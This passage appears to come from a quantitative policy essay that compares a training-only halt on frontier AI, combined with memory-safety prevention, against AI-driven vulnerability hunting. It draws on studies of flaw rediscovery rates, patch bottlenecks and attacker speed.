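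The real effect could be larger than the model's. Yearly finds in the model are *S*/*L*, so halving *L* would only double them at first. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high and critical vulnerabilities from notable organisations in June 2026, about 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. But defenders found June's vulnerabilities with AI models they would keep in a training-only halt.

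### Changing the assumptions

The table below gives the remaining stock for prevention in a halt, then for better hunting without one. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | Prevention draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 77% / 72% | 51% / 55% | 39% / 51% | After 2.3 years |
| Prevention takes five years to phase in | 98% / 72% | 82% / 55% | 60% / 51% | After 6 years |
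| Mean lifetime is 7 years, and hunting halves it to 3.5 | 91% / 88% | 76% / 71% | 64% / 62% | After 6.4 years |
| Prevention works on only a third of flaws | 92% / 72% | 84% / 55% | 80% / 51% | Never |
| Half the stock is old and hidden | 87% / 72% | 71% / 47% | 62% / 38% | After more than 60 years |
| Maintainers can repair only 10% more flaws a year | 77% / 96% | 51% / 88% | 39% / 80% | At once |

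If the inflow falls in a straight line over five years, prevention replaces almost none of the lost bug hunting in the first year. Android's experience suggests even five years may be optimistic.

Memory errors are only about a third of the flaws that attackers exploit. If prevention stops 70 per cent of the flaws it covers, it must cover more than 71 per cent of all flaws to catch up with bug hunting. Memory safety alone would fall just short even if memory errors made up 70 per cent of flaws, the old industry figure. Adding safe types, restricted file access and plain data formats could raise coverage to 84 per cent at most, and prevention would then catch up after 4.3 years.

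In practice, prevention will be delayed and have only partial coverage. It would then achieve 13 per cent of the reduction that better hunting would have achieved after three years, and 27 per cent after five. With 84 per cent coverage, it would achieve 32 and 68 per cent. These estimates are more believable than the main one, though safe types could arrive sooner than the five-year schedule assumes.

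Under an exponential curve, few flaws would be very old, but AI models keep finding very old ones. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) describes such a stock better with a power law, in which the discovery rate keeps falling but some flaws surface only after a very long time. In its scenarios, a simple fuzzer stops finding flaws within months, while people, and an AI that works like them but ten times faster, are still finding flaws ten years later.

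The row in the table assumes that half the stock of flaws has a mean lifetime of 20 years, and that the next model can cut this to 2.5 years. Prevention then looks much worse, because it doesn't remove those flaws. But the assumption is harsh. In the power-law model, discovery depends on the number of attempts, which is the rate of attempts multiplied by the time spent. A training-only halt doesn't limit that number, so defenders could find some of the hidden flaws by running today's models for longer.

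Slow repair can limit the gains from bug hunting, a limit that prevention avoids. To halve *L*, maintainers would at first have to repair twice as many flaws, if every removal counts as a repair. If they had capacity for only 10 per cent more repairs, they would reduce the stock by 4 percentage points a year, however many reports they received.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) includes the same bottleneck in a fuller model of a company's network. Discovered flaws join a queue, which grows without limit if they arrive faster than staff can clear them. A long queue also makes staff worse at picking out the urgent cases. Refactoring, hardening and retiring old software remove flaws before they reach the queue.

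In Faghani's simulation of 260 connected systems, with discovery eight times faster than normal, doubling repair capacity left an average backlog of 0.33 flaws per system, while weakening the links between systems by 60 per cent left 0.88. Faghani writes in the abstract that weaker links can limit the spread of an attack more than faster repair does, but in the published results for the network with a few central hubs, faster repair also limited the spread more. Because the inputs are invented, the useful result is that flaws queue for repair, not the exact ranking of the two measures.

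This row is better supported by real repair figures than the others. Open-source maintainers had made only 629 patches from Anthropic's reports by November, while the company had fixed far more issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The two kinds of issue may differ greatly in difficulty.

AI may not remove the patching bottleneck soon. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex vulnerabilities. The models rarely closed every route to an exploit without breaking something else. Their patches often blocked one route and passed the tests but left the root cause in place. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine patches, but maintainers most need help with the hard ones.

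Rewriting old code is one of two changes to the equation that matter as much as anything in the table. If teams replaced a tenth of it each year, the mean lifetime would fall from 2.5 years to 2, and the stock would be 70 per cent after one year and 41 per cent after three. Prevention would match better hunting within six months. But that is a lot of code to rewrite. Google alone has about a billion lines of C++, so it would have to replace 100 million lines a year, as many as The Great Refactor aims to translate in total. Teams would have to start with the code that has the most flaws.

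Variant (b) is a halt on use, which makes hunting worse than it is now. If *L* rises from 2.5 years to four, prevention at *f* = 0.3 from the first day still cuts the stock to 73 per cent of its starting level after three years, whereas without prevention it rises to 132 per cent. Prevention is therefore worth more under this variant, even though it cannot match what better models would have done.

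### How often two searchers find the same flaw

An existing flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, treats the value of a bug report as depending on whether an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they look at how often honest bug hunters independently find the same flaw.

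*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) put this rediscovery rate at 12.7 per cent across its data, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1 to 9 per cent. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* estimated that outsiders found about 5.7 per cent of a secret stockpile of exploits in a year. RAND's data came from owners willing to share it, who may not be typical.

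RAND and Herr and colleagues pointed out in a joint presentation that a low rediscovery rate has two possible explanations. Flaws may be hard to find, so an attacker will probably miss the one a defender has just fixed. Or flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom pick the same one, so fixing one does little good because the attacker will find another. Both explanations lower the value of a single repair, but only the second makes prevention look better than hunting.

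Evidence from AI models supports the second. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects. Of the 121 distinct issues that remained after validation, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

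These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many issues the models missed, based on a method biologists use to count fish. The models made 143 finds, about 48 each, and any two models shared fewer than eight issues on average. So each model found about 16 per cent of the issues that another model had found. If each model also found about 16 per cent of all the issues, the three projects contain about 300, and the models together missed more than half. The true number is probably higher, because different models are more likely to find the same obvious issues, which inflates the overlap.

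That makes it harder to eliminate the stock of existing flaws by hunting. It also means that an attacker with GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, may know about flaws that a defender with a better model has not found.

Other tests found more overlap. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that Google runs on new code in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. From April to September, the AI system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25 per cent. Bug reports tend to understate the overlap, since developers may fix a flaw before the other tool can find it. Groß estimated the overlap at about 60 per cent in experiments on older flaws.

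On either figure, Fuzzilli alone found more than half of what the two tools found together. Fuzzers would keep working during a halt on AI use, so defenders of V8 would lose less than half of this automated bug hunting. V8 is a favourable case because Google built Fuzzilli specifically for JavaScript engines.

People also find the same bugs more often when they use the same tool. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, attributes many of curl's duplicate reports to several people running the same tools. During a training halt, attackers and defenders would use the same few models for years. They would probably find more and more of the same bugs, which would make each repair more valuable than the old rediscovery rates suggest.

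*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten cheap models the files that contained 95 known vulnerabilities, all originally found by AI. The best model rediscovered 65 in four passes. One pass by each of four different models found about 68, and twelve passes spread over three inexpensive models found 70 for $66, about half the cost of four passes by the best model. So defenders can find more vulnerabilities by mixing frozen models, without waiting for a better one.

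Most of the researchers work for AISLE, which sells an AI scanner. Telling a model which files to read also removes much of the difficulty. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reported weaker results on six bugs linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found the intended bug in five of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none.

The cheap models often missed flaws in C, where prevention could help. In *HoF-Bench*, the median model found 81 per cent of the JavaScript flaws but only 31 per cent of those in C. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed when given a security briefing on the code were in C. Not all of the C flaws are memory errors, but Rust is meant to replace C. During a halt, existing models could therefore concentrate on web software, where Rust has little to offer, while engineers work on the C code.

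### The race between finder and attacker

A flaw that a defender finds stays dangerous until every user has the fix. Preventing the flaw avoids this race against attackers. For Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

AI is shortening the time available to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that flaws are rediscovered more often as models improve. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes serious flaws, and 45 days for the rest. After a patch, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full details. The shorter deadlines are reasonable if others will soon find the same flaws anyway, but they are hard on volunteers with a long queue and leave less time for users who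 install patches late.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) mathematically models how attackers gather around each flaw until someone fixes it. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. If either falls behind, a few flaws stay open so long and attract so many attacks that the average becomes infinite. Better hunting therefore can't compensate for slow patching, but a halt that slows the growth of attacks makes both conditions easier to meet.

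To include attackers in the stock equation, suppose they find each remaining flaw at a constant rate, so that their yearly finds are proportional to the stock, and that the next model would make them *m* times as fast. After three years, their yearly finds would be proportional to 0.51 in a halt with prevention and to 0.55*m* without a halt, so the halt would be better for defenders even if the next model gave attackers no help.

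With the more realistic kind of prevention, phased in over five years and limited to a third of flaws, the stock after three years is 94 per cent. The halt is then better only if *m* is above about 1.7, compared with 1.8 with no prevention.

The answer depends mostly on who gets the next model. If attackers and defenders both search twice as fast, *m* is 2 and defenders do better with a halt. If a scheme like Project Glasswing gives defenders a long head start, *m* stays close to 1 and a halt leaves them much worse off. The forecast by Carlini and colleagues that defenders will eventually win in effect depends on *m* staying low. Mythos Preview improved much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them, which is a reason to doubt that *m* will stay low.

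A halt may also slow attackers less than the calculation assumes, because open models may catch up with today's best ones. Attackers would then find bugs faster during the halt as well, though only up to the rate possible with the best models when training stopped.

Counting flaws also hides how little an attacker needs. Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites earlier work showing that a defender has to work much harder than a determined attacker to prevent even one break-in. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and an attacker has a 5.7 per cent chance of finding each one within a year, borrowing RAND's figure. The chance of finding at least one is

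1 − (1 − 0.057)¹⁰⁰ = 99.7 per cent.

The main estimate leaves 51 flaws after three years of prevention, and with that many the figure is still 95 per cent. With ten flaws it is 44 per cent. When a program has many flaws, halving their number does little to protect a person whose phone is targeted, whether prevention or hunting removes them. Defenders gain much more by removing nearly all the flaws from one exposed component than by removing the same number from all over a large program. They could, for example, rewrite an image decoder in Rust or prove that a small library never corrupts memory.
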